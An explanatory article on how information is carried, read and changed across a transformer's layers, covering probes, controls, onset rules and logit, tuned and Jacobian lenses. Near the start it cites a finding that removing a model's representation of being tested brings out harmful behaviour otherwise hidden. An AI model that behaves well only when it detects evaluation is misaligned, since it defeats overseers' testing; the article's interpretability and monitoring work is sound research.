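# How internal states change across a transformer's layers: when they can be read, when they affect the output, and whether they last

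## What it means to follow a state through the layers

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes a text and computes a score for every word or piece of a word that could come next. The computation runs through a series of layers, where the network's internal numbers come to carry information that may appear in neither the text nor the answer, such as whether a statement is true or how many items a list has had so far. Interpretability researchers, who study what such networks compute internally, have methods for reading and changing this information. Following a state through the layers means using these methods at one layer after another to learn where a piece of information first exists, where it affects the output, and what happens to it afterwards.

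People who monitor models need to know whether the information they read still affects the output. A reading from too late a layer, or from the wrong word, can be accurate even though the model no longer uses that information. People who steer models need to know at which layers a change can still affect the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that removing a model's internal representation of being in a test can bring out harmful behaviour that otherwise stayed hidden. Such a removal works only if later layers have yet to read the representation.

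### How a transformer carries information

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each token's position in the sequence, the model holds a vector, a list of numbers whose length ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in some large ones. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, which identifies the token and little else. Each layer then adds its output to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because all the layers pass information through it and it does no processing itself.

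A layer has two parts. For each position, attention computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of what their streams hold, and adds the result to the stream at the position in question. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network in its own right) then transforms the vector at each position separately and adds its result too. For one position:

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l+1) + m(l+1)

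Here h(l) is the residual stream after l layers, h(0) is the embedding, and a(l+1) and m(l+1) are the attention and MLP outputs of layer l+1. The layer contribution is the sum of these two outputs. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) computes it as h(l+1) − h(l), which requires only two recorded vectors. Like many papers, it counts layers from zero, so its layer numbers are one lower than those here.

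After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the last position into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes all these components in a single notation.

Writing the update out layer by layer gives a form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat as central to the whole approach:

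h(l) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(l) + m(l)]

No step in this sum deletes an earlier term. If layer 3 adds a vector and no later layer adds its opposite, that vector is still part of the stream at layer 40, and layer 41 can use it directly without the layers in between doing anything to pass it on. However, the model normalises the stream before each attention or MLP computation, which roughly means dividing it by its length. Csordás and colleagues found that this length grows rapidly with depth in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, so a vector that stays the same size makes up a smaller and smaller share of what later layers receive.

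Information can also move between positions, but only through attention. An attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within a layer) reads from the stream at one position and writes to the stream at another. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) draws the model as a grid with positions running across and layers running up. Information never moves to an earlier position or a shallower layer, so a result that first appears in a deep layer is unavailable to the shallower layers at every later position. Locating information in this grid requires both a layer and a position, so a measurement that gives only the layer is incomplete.

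Layer numbers are hard to compare between a model with 28 layers and one with 80, so researchers often use relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. Some evidence supports this comparison. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from each layer of a shallow Qwen model to each layer of a deeper, separately trained one, and the layers at equal relative depth matched best.

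In some recent models, the state is not a simple sum of layer outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a stream of several parallel vectors, with the update X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l)), where F is the layer and A, B and C are matrices that depend partly on the input. Because B mixes the parallel vectors at every layer, information can pass from one to another without any layer having written it there. Kimi K3, an open model with 93 layers, groups its layers into 8 blocks, according to Su (2026) in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*. Each layer's input is a weighted mixture of the earlier blocks' outputs, with learned weights instead of a fixed weight of one. Information could therefore drop out of one layer's input and return in a later one without having been deleted. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream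 and do not transfer directly to models with several.

### States, directions and three landmarks

A state is the value of one specified variable, such as whether a statement is true, as represented in the residual stream at a given layer and token position. The simplest way for a vector to represent a state is along a direction in the stream's space, with different values of the state at different points along it. A dot product with the direction then reads the state, and adding a multiple of the direction changes it. The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent concepts this way. Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples. They also caution that finding one direction that steers a behaviour does not show that the model encodes the concept only in that form.

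Three landmarks describe a state's course through the layers. The decodability onset is the first layer at which a linear probe reliably outperforms its controls. The probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to recover the state from the residual stream. The intervention onset is the first layer at which a specified intervention changes the output more than its control does. The causal peak is the layer at which that intervention has its largest effect.

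A low decodability onset does not show whether the model uses the state, a point that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes about probes in general. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example. Its probes could read nesting depth from the residual stream of transformers that process bracket sequences, yet removing the directions they read it from had little effect on the models' accuracy. Interventions inside the attention computation showed that these directions did help determine which positions a later attention step read from, but the continued presence of depth in the residual stream made almost no difference.

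An intervention onset can also come very late. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, a 2026 study of language models trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward), used 100 pairs of game boards with different best moves. Replacing the stream at the answer position with the stream from the paired board at layer 25 of 28 produced the paired board's best move in 66 pairs. Without any replacement, this happened in 10 pairs, and a stream from an unrelated board moved the prediction in only 12. Using the paired board's stream at layers 13, 17 and 21 left behaviour unchanged. The onset for this intervention at this position is therefore after layer 21 and no later than layer 25, a relative depth between 0.75 and 0.89.

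### A constructed example with five layers

Suppose a five-layer model reads a text in which two positions matter: a source position and the final position, where the model gives its answer. The state is a bit b, either +1 or −1. Assume that a linear probe cannot read the bit from the source token's embedding, so the model has to compute it.

- In layer 1, the MLP at the source position adds b·u to the stream, where u is some direction.
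- In layer 3, an attention head reads the source position along u and adds b·v to the stream at the final position, where v is another direction.
- In layer 5, the MLP at the final position reads along v and adds b·w. The unembedding turns w into a higher score for "yes" and a lower one for "no".

Layers 2 and 4 add nothing related to the bit. The three directions are perpendicular to one another, and the unembedding ignores u and v. We can apply two tests after every layer, at both positions. In the first, we train a probe for the bit. In the second, we swap the bit by replacing the whole vector with the corresponding vector from a second run in which b has the opposite value, then let the remaining layers run.

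| After layer | Source holds | Probe reads the bit at the source | Swap at the source changes the output | Final position holds | Probe reads the bit at the final position | Swap at the final position changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b·u | yes | yes | nothing about b | no | no |
| 2 | b·u | yes | yes | nothing about b | no | no |
| 3 | b·u | yes | **no** | b·v | yes | yes |
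| 4 | b·u | yes | **no** | b·v | yes | yes |
| 5 | b·u | yes | **no** | b·v + b·w | yes | yes |

The cells in bold show that a probe can still read the bit at the source after changing it there has stopped affecting the answer. Layer 3 computes its attention from the stream as it stands after layer 2, so a swap at the source after layer 3 is too late to change the answer. But the bit stays in the source stream to the end, and a probe there is as accurate at layer 5 as at layer 1.

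Decodability onset and intervention onset coincide at each position, at layer 1 for the source and layer 3 for the final position. A study that probed the source but swapped states only at the final position would find a two-layer gap between when the state can be read and when swapping it affects the output, but only because it compared different positions. The causal peak is a plateau here because every effective swap completely reverses the answer. In real models, the effect usually varies from layer to layer.

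The kind of intervention matters as much as the position. Suppose a researcher steers the model by adding −2b·v to the stream at the final position after layer 1. The stream there doesn't carry the bit yet, so swapping the whole vector would have no effect. But the added vector persists, layer 3 adds b·v to it, and layer 5 reads −b·v and gives the wrong answer. The intervention onset for steering along v therefore comes before the decodability onset. After layer 5, steering along v has no effect because nothing reads v, but swapping the whole vector still changes the output through w. An intervention onset is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which intervention was used.

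The two-position pattern is less clean in real models. *For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) tested the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct on choosing between "able" and "unable" in sentences like "John studied hard, so he was able to pass the exam". Replacing "so" with "yet" reverses the correct choice. Swapping activations at the "so" or "yet" token changed the answer in early to middle layers. At the last token, swaps began to change the answer around layer 15, a relative depth of 0.47. The paper also reports that swaps in the highest layers fail at both positions. At the last token, this is plausible for swaps of a single layer's attention output, which the paper also tested. It cannot be true for swaps of the whole residual stream, because only the unembedding remains after the final layer, so the swapped-in vector must produce the answer from the run it came from.

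*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar decline with depth for concept vectors injected into Llama 3.1 8B. The score for causal effect was 0.40 when the researchers injected the vectors at layers 1 to 10, 0.04 at layers 12 to 21 and 0.002 at layers 21 to 30, compared with 0.56 for all layers together. The researchers suggest that the relevant information may already have moved elsewhere by the later layers. That fits the source column of the table, but the score would also decline if the vectors no longer matched the directions the model uses at those depths.

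### Five fates of a state

The example shows two of the five things that can happen to a state after a layer writes it. The state stays at the source position, along the same direction u, through all the remaining layers. Attention also copies it to another position, leaving the original in place. The copy can lie along a different direction, which in this example is v.

Small changes to the example produce the other three. If layer 2 adds −b·u + b·u′ at the source, the bit moves from direction u to direction u′, which is a rotation. A probe trained at layer 1 then fails at layer 2, but a newly trained one succeeds, and the answer is unaffected if layer 3 reads along u′. If layer 2 instead moves the bit to one new direction when the source token is a noun and to another when it is a verb, the state splits. Each direction carries part of what u carried, and a researcher who tested only nouns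 would miss the direction used for verbs.

Finally, a state can be overwritten, meaning that a later layer's contribution removes it. In the example, this happens if layer 4 adds −b·u at the source. Probes at the source then stop working from layer 4 onward, but the model's answers do not change, because layer 3 has already copied the state to another position. A state may therefore disappear from a position after it is no longer needed there.

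Overwriting would make sense if the stream has too few dimensions for everything the layers write to it. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They found hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space by reading information from the stream and writing its negative back. Csordás and colleagues found that in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, after the earliest layers, what each layer adds tends to point partly against the existing stream. They interpret this as erasure, but an average over the whole vector doesn't show which states the layers erase.

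*Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) follows one state, the identity of the previous token, through a standard 12-layer transformer. The loss of a linear probe for this state (higher is worse) rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, as the residual stream was turning into a prediction of the next token. The model could have overwritten the previous token's identity or changed it into a form that a linear probe cannot read.

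## Finding the layer at which a probe can read a state

To find a decodability onset, researchers train the same type of probe at every layer and look for the first layer where it reliably beats its controls. The result depends mostly on the training examples, the choice of controls, and the margin by which the probe must beat them.

### From a variable to a curve

Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, looked for the layer at which six open models come to represent the misconception behind a wrong answer to a school maths question. The procedure starts with a variable that has a definite value for every input. Their two variables were which of 23 misconceptions explains a wrong option and whether an option is correct.

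The inputs should differ in this variable and in as little else as possible. For the truth of a statement, the inputs could be pairs such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". Real data is rarely this well controlled. Three in four of the maths options are wrong, so a probe that always answers "wrong" is right 75% of the time, and the study's correctness probes reached accuracies of only 74% to 79%. Its main measure was therefore macro-F1, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. Chance is 0.5 on that measure, and the correctness probes scored 0.58 to 0.71.

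The probed token must come after the words that determine the state, because information only moves from earlier tokens to later ones. It should also play the same role in every input. Kavuri and colleagues used the last token of the option. Some studies instead average the residual stream over the whole text, but the result then doesn't show where in the text the state was readable.

A script runs the model once on each input and records the residual stream at the chosen position after every layer, counting the embedding as layer 0. Each layer gets its own probe, since the direction that represents the state may change between layers. All the probes should have the same type and settings. The norm of the residual stream grows with depth, so a fixed penalty on large weights would restrict the probes in early layers more than those in late ones. Rescaling every dimension to the same mean and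 spread, using statistics from the training data only, avoids this.

Finally, the test inputs should differ from the training inputs in wording or topic. With a random split, near-copies of the test inputs end up in the training data, and the probe can score well by matching them. Kavuri and colleagues kept all questions on a topic together, so every probe was tested on topics absent from its training data. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, kept all questions about the same picture in the same split. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of probes that detect errors, held out one type of error from training.

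### Choosing the probe

Let μ+ and μ− be the mean vectors of the two classes at one layer, and Σ the covariance within the classes, which describes how the vectors vary when the state stays the same. Each of the common linear probes computes w·h + b and classifies by the sign. They differ in how they choose w:

- Difference of class means: w = μ+ − μ−
- Whitened difference of means: w = Σ⁻¹(μ+ − μ−)
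- Logistic regression: the w and b that minimise −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖w‖², where p(+ | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) and the sum runs over the training examples

These probes find different directions when something unrelated to the state varies along a direction that isn't perpendicular to the state's own. Suppose a true statement puts a two-dimensional vector at (1, 0) and a false one puts it at (−1, 0). Sentence length then adds f·(1, 1), where f follows a standard normal distribution, and other sources add a tiny amount of noise. The difference of means points along (1, 0), the direction in which truth varies, but projecting onto it gives ±1 + f, which has the right sign only 84% of the time. The whitened probe points along (1, −1), where the contributions of f cancel, so it is almost always right. Logistic regression also turns towards (1, −1), because it optimises only the classification.

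*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) treats this turn as a weakness of logistic regression, since the resulting direction is no longer the one along which the model represents truth. That matters when adding the direction to the residual stream. The turn is an advantage when finding an onset, because the only question then is whether the state is readable.

The directions that different probing methods find can be nearly identical or almost completely different. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the directions from logistic regression and the difference of means at every layer of a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, their average cosine similarity was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more, it was 0.80.

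Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found much less agreement. They gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions in the system prompt and the user message, then used probes at the last prompt token to predict which instruction the response would follow. They scored the probes by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes.

| Probe | Peak balanced accuracy | Layer of the peak |
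|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.81 | 14 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 20 |
| Whitened difference of means | 0.97 | 26 |

The difference of means was almost perpendicular to the other two directions, with average absolute cosines of 0.02 and 0.07. The whitened and logistic directions had a cosine of 0.30 with each other. Changing the probe moved the best layer by up to 12 of the model's 32 layers, so a reported layer is hard to interpret unless the paper also names the probe.

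Whitening also needs a lot of data. For a stream of 4,096 dimensions, Σ has more than eight million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if there are fewer examples than dimensions. Adding a small constant to its diagonal makes it invertible, but the result still depends heavily on directions the data barely covers. Logistic regression with a penalty is the safer default for small datasets.

### The separation score

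It is also possible to measure how far apart the classes are without training a classifier. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, computes for each layer

S(l) = ‖μ+ − μ−‖ / √(½(tr Σ+ + tr Σ−))

where Σ+ and Σ− are the covariances of the two classes and tr adds up the variances over all dimensions. The score is the distance between the class means divided by the typical spread within a class. The companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), uses the name "Fisher-normalized separation score", which is misleading. Fisher's criterion divides by the spread along the direction that the probe reads, while S(l) divides by the spread in every direction. Henry's revised version states outright that S(l) is not Fisher's criterion.

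In the two-dimensional example, the separation score is 2/√2, or about 1.41, and a linear probe can be almost perfect. If the same total amount of unrelated variation lay along (1, 0) instead, the score would still be 1.41, but no linear probe could be right more than 76% of the time. S(l) is useful for a quick scan over many models and concepts, but finding an onset also requires a probe. In Henry's scan of 35 models and 7 concepts, S(l) often had several peaks, with an average of 2.2 separate regions per concept and model, so a state's curve may rise more than once.

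### What the probe has to beat

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. With balanced classes and a clean split, its accuracy should be at chance. A higher score points to a leak between training and test data or to uneven classes. Balp-Straffon and colleagues got 0.494 to 0.498 with shuffled labels, so overfitting does not explain the 0.97 they got with the real labels.

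An untrained copy of the model is the control for whether the model learned to compute the state, which shuffling the labels cannot show. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, added a large vector to the residual stream at one of nine sentences and trained a probe at the end of the prompt to identify the sentence. Before OLMo 3 32B was trained, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels, but only because random attention layers pass some of their input along.

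*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent social emotions in a dead fish, turns this control into a statistical test. It trains the same probe on B randomised copies of the model and computes

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1)

Comparing probes on a trained model with probes on copies that have random weights measures what training has added. When BERT, an early transformer, was compared with 100 such copies, probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing at classifying the sentiment of film reviews, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the copies. According to the paper, the other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings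 and survives random layers.

A probe on the input embeddings measures how well a concept can be read before any layer runs. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a probe for the concept of ambition reached 87% accuracy on the averaged input embeddings of Llama-3-8B. Texts about ambition contain different words from other texts, and a probe can detect that difference without any processing by the model. When accuracy starts this high, its curve across layers gives little evidence of when the model works anything out.

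Researchers can rewrite the inputs so that both classes use the same words, or compare the probe with a stronger baseline than chance. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires its probe for combinations of words to beat a classifier based on word counts by at least 10 percentage points. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a classifier on the type of conflict, the styles of the two instructions and which side had which instruction. It reached 0.80 without access to the model, so the activations account for only 17 of the probe's 47 points above chance. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) subtracts the embedding layer's score from the score of every later layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the resulting score for reasoning was below zero between layers 6 and 14 and recovered only at layer 15.

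### Control tasks

Probes can also memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict it. A probe can succeed at this control task only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, a linear probe and a small neural network labelled parts of speech with 97.2% and 97.3% accuracy. But the linear probe scored 71.2% on the random tags and the network 92.8%, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5 points.

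This affects onsets because probes can memorise more easily at some layers than at others. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can access word identity more easily in the first layer. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that token identity is also easy to read in the earliest layers of current models. A probe that relies on word identity will therefore tend to give an onset that is too early.

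*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random tags are a poor comparison. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy for the control is just to memorise each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations. This measure also includes the effort of learning the task.

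The objection is much weaker if the control targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into a run without that reasoning. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, which shows that they read something besides position.

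### Turning the curve into an onset

Suppose a model has 12 layers and a state with two equally common values. Each probe has 1,000 test items, and the control scores 0.50 at every layer.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

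A fixed threshold of 0.60, as used in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, puts the onset at layer 5. The threshold is arbitrary but easy to apply consistently across many models.

If the onset is the first layer whose 95% confidence interval lies above the control, it is layer 3. With 1,000 items the interval extends about 0.03 either side of the accuracy, so 0.55 is clearly above the control and 0.51 is not. With 100 items the onset would be layer 5, and with 10,000 it would be layer 2. If the control were a probe on the averaged input embeddings and scored 0.60, the onset would be layer 7.

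A change-point rule finds where the curve starts to climb steeply. One version, adapted from a rule Henry describes for curves with a single peak, picks the first of at least two consecutive layers whose gains each exceed half the largest gain. The largest gain here is 0.11, at layer 8, and the gains at layers 7 and 8 both exceed 0.055, so the onset is layer 7. Henry first averages each layer with its two neighbours, which would move the onset to layer 6 because the average there includes part of the jump at layer 7.

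Kavuri and colleagues set the threshold relative to the peak score. If c is the chance score, s* is the highest score and r is a chosen fraction, the onset is the first layer whose score is at least c + r(s* − c). With r = 0.8, the threshold in the invented example is 0.83, which the curve first reaches at layer 9.

The choice of r also has a large effect in real data. Raising r from 0.6 to 0.9 moved the onset for misconceptions in Llama-3.1-8B from a relative depth of 0.09 to 0.69. The order in which misconceptions and correctness became readable was more stable. Misconceptions came first in all six models for r from 0.6 to 0.8, and in four of the six at 0.9.

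The confidence interval is the rule that matches the definition of a decodability onset, provided the probe is compared with the strongest control and not with chance. Testing many layers produces some false positives, so the interval should be wider than for a single test, or the rule should require two consecutive layers. A probe can pass this test with an accuracy of 0.55, which is too low to be useful for most purposes, so a paper should also give the layer at which accuracy reaches most of its peak, and preferably show the whole curve.

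### What a high score can mean

A probe can outperform every control and still read something other than what its label suggests. Much of what the residual stream carries is input that no later layer has removed. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed pictures to three vision-language models and asked whether a particular object was present. Linear probes on the stream could also read the number of other objects in the picture, and the object's size and material when the question mentioned neither.

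A probe may also be detecting something that correlates with the label. Kavuri and colleagues found that their probes were 41% to 47% accurate after a wrong option, but already 40% to 45% accurate at the end of the question, before the model had read any answer option. They consider this consistent with models anticipating likely errors. But questions about rounding tend to produce rounding errors, so a probe that recognised the type of question would also do well, and they acknowledge that this may explain part of the result.

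Probes can often read a model's final answer before the model finishes writing out its reasoning. The model may have already decided, or the probe may be detecting the next word, because just before a model writes a candidate answer, its state has to contain whatever is needed to produce that word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested the second explanation in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*.

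Their main task, DecisionDepth, uses synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers that play symmetrical roles. In puzzles that the model solved correctly, they found the first place where the model named a wrong candidate in its reasoning before it had named the right one. At the token just before that name, they trained two probes of the same form, one to predict the candidate about to appear and one to predict the final answer. The two targets always differ at this position, so a probe that reads the next word cannot be mistaken for one that reads the answer.

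The targets also have different chance levels. With K candidates, a random guess is right with probability 1/K for the final answer but 1/(K − 1) for the next mention, because the next mention is always one of the wrong candidates. The emission gap is the next-mention probe's accuracy above its chance level minus the final-answer probe's accuracy above its own.

| Model | Puzzles | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Emission gap (95% interval) |
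|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 (0.648 to 0.744) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 (0.514 to 0.632) |

The same pattern held across the layers of Qwen3.5-4B. At layer 16 of 32, the probe could read neither target. From layer 20 onwards, it could read the next mention with at least 0.906 accuracy, but its accuracy for the final answer never clearly exceeded chance. In the model's conclusion, accuracy for the final answer was at chance 16 tokens before the model wrote it, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before. A study that probed only the last of these positions could have mistaken the high accuracy for evidence of an early decision.

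Han and colleagues also tested whether their probe was sensitive enough by adding the correct candidate's own vector to the Qwen states and retraining the final-answer probe. Its accuracy was 0.975 with the full vector, 0.317 with a tenth of it and 0.249 with a thirtieth, compared with 0.221 without it. The probe would therefore have detected a fairly weak signal along that direction, but it could still have missed an answer that the model represents along another direction.

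This result did not hold in a further test, in which Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, after writing out its reasoning. The probe could draw on all the preceding tokens. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 0.628, and the probe for the next option beat its baseline by only 0.230. The final answer was readable even before the reasoning had mentioned any option. When the model went on to answer wrongly, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. The model, the task, the positions and the probe all differed between the two experiments, so it is unclear which change reversed the order.

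Han and colleagues then tried to find out whether the readable signal affects behaviour. They steered the states at layer 20 towards a different candidate, following the direction that most increased the probe's preference for it. As a check on the method, they had required beforehand that steering at the position of the answer itself should change the answer. It changed none of 400 answers. Steering just before wrong candidates changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. Because the check had failed, they drew no conclusion about whether the signal affects behaviour.

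In an exploratory follow-up, they replaced the whole state just before one candidate's name with the state just before another's. The model then wrote the other candidate's name in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, but they had not decided in advance how small a change would count as no effect. They also point out that the swap was almost certain to change the next word, because the state just before a word has to contain the information that produces it.

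Researchers who probe for a model's final answer while it writes out its reasoning should also train a second probe, at the same positions, for the answer the model is about to write. If the final-answer probe still works where these two answers differ, the upcoming words don't explain its score.

### When a linear probe finds nothing

A low score may mean that the state is absent, or that it is present in a form a linear probe cannot read. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proves that the second case occurs in a simplified transformer. Before normalisation, no linear probe can separate true from false statements in general, but the vectors for the two classes have different lengths. Normalisation divides each vector by its length, which gives the classes different values along a fixed direction that a linear probe can read. A study that records the residual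 stream only before normalisation could therefore miss a state that the next layer receives in linear form, so it is worth probing the stream both before and after normalisation.

A small neural network can find some states that a linear probe misses. If the network does much better than the linear probe on held-out data, the state is present in a nonlinear form. Kavuri and colleagues found no such gain for misconceptions, where the linear probe did at least as well in 11 of 12 comparisons. A larger probe can also simply memorise more of its training data. When Han and colleagues tried to read the final answer before the reasoning began, increasing the probe's size raised its accuracy on the training data from 0.300 to 0.959, but its accuracy on held-out data stayed between 0.157 and 0.193, around the chance level of 0.176.

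A probe may also miss a state that is readable from the whole sequence but not from every token in it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) probed DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for its final multiple-choice answer. A linear probe that read one token at a time reached 31.85% accuracy at its best layer. A probe that learned how much weight to give each token in the sequence reached 87.98%, compared with 28.24% when trained on random labels.

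Sometimes a probe fails to read a state because its training failed. Han and colleagues tried to repeat their puzzle experiment with the kind of probe that had worked on MMLU. In Qwen3.5-4B, training loss fell for only 2 of the 12 probes for the next mention. A simpler probe had read the next mention with 0.966 accuracy in the same model and task, though at somewhat different positions. They did not report accuracies for the failed probes because a low score would have reflected the training procedure rather than the model.

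## Reading intermediate layers in the model's own vocabulary

A probe can find only the state that researchers trained it to find, and training it takes labelled examples. The unembedding offers a way around both limits. It already connects directions in the residual stream with words, so applying it to an intermediate vector gives a ranked list of words, and nobody has to choose a state in advance. Researchers call methods of this kind lenses. The three main ones all compute

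lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(M·h + c))

where h is the residual stream after some layer, norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding. They differ only in M and c:

- The logit lens leaves h as it is, so M is the identity matrix and c is zero.
- The tuned lens learns M and c separately for each layer, so that the result matches the model's final output.
- The Jacobian lens sets M to the average effect that a small change in h has on the final layers, and c to zero.

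### The logit lens

The logit lens normalises the residual stream vector at an intermediate layer, multiplies it by the unembedding and sorts the resulting token scores. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 and found that the distributions from GPT-2's intermediate layers moved fairly steadily towards the final answer. The final vector is the intermediate vector plus the contributions of all later layers, so the lens in effect sets those contributions to zero. It assumes that a direction the unembedding maps to "Paris" already represents "Paris" at the intermediate layer. This holds reasonably well near the output because every layer adds to the same vector.

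The logit lens often fails at earlier layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave some words too much probability and others too little, regardless of the text. Its average word distribution differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differed by only 0.0068 bits. A word may therefore rise in the ranking from one layer to the next because the lens is less biased at the later layer.

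### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues addressed this problem by learning a matrix A and a vector b for each layer. They initialised A as the identity and b as zero, then ran the frozen model on ordinary text and adjusted A and b to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p·log(p/q), where p is the model's final distribution over the next token and q is the lens's distribution. They trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. This training needs no labels because the model's own output is the target.

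The tuned lens allows the coordinates to change from layer to layer, but assumes that a linear map and a constant can undo the change. Belrose and colleagues found evidence of such a change. The covariance of the residual stream drifted with depth in Pythia 12B, and the more it differed between two layers, the worse a map trained at one worked at the other (a rank correlation of −0.78). The tuned lens also had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the model's output better.

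The tuned lens's weakness comes from its training target. If a layer holds enough information to predict the answer, the lens learns to predict it, even if the model hasn't worked it out yet. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026), which introduced the Jacobian lens, gives an example in which the model had to identify Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively deeper layers. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from b, which is the same for every input.

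A ranked list also omits much of the information in the scores. Fedzechkina and colleagues kept only the tuned lens's scores for the two main answer words at each layer of their vision-language models. Probes on those scores still recovered much of what probes on the full stream had found about the picture.

### The Jacobian lens

A Jacobian is a matrix of partial derivatives. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of a final-layer vector per unit of change in one number of an intermediate vector. The lens averages these matrices over many contexts:

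J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(l, t)

The average runs over source positions t, over target positions t′ at or after t, and over a corpus of text. It includes later positions because the word that a vector makes more likely may come much later in the text. The averaging is meant to separate a direction's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one particular prompt.

The computation has four steps:

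1. Run the model on a passage and keep the residual stream at every layer.
2. Choose one dimension of the target vector, add up its values over all positions, and backpropagate. A single backward pass gives the gradients for every layer and position.
3. Average the gradients over the source positions. The result is one row of this passage's matrix for each layer.
4. Repeat for every dimension, then average the matrices over passages.

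Step 2 sums where the formula averages, but with passages of equal length the two results differ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, though ten were enough to beat both other lenses. A stream with 5,000 dimensions requires 5,000 backward passes per passage. Each word w has its own direction at each layer, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes as J(l)ᵀ·Γ·u(w), where u(w) is the word's row in the unembedding and Γ is the learned scaling in the final normalisation. The dot product of h with this direction gives the word's score, up to a factor that is the same for all words.

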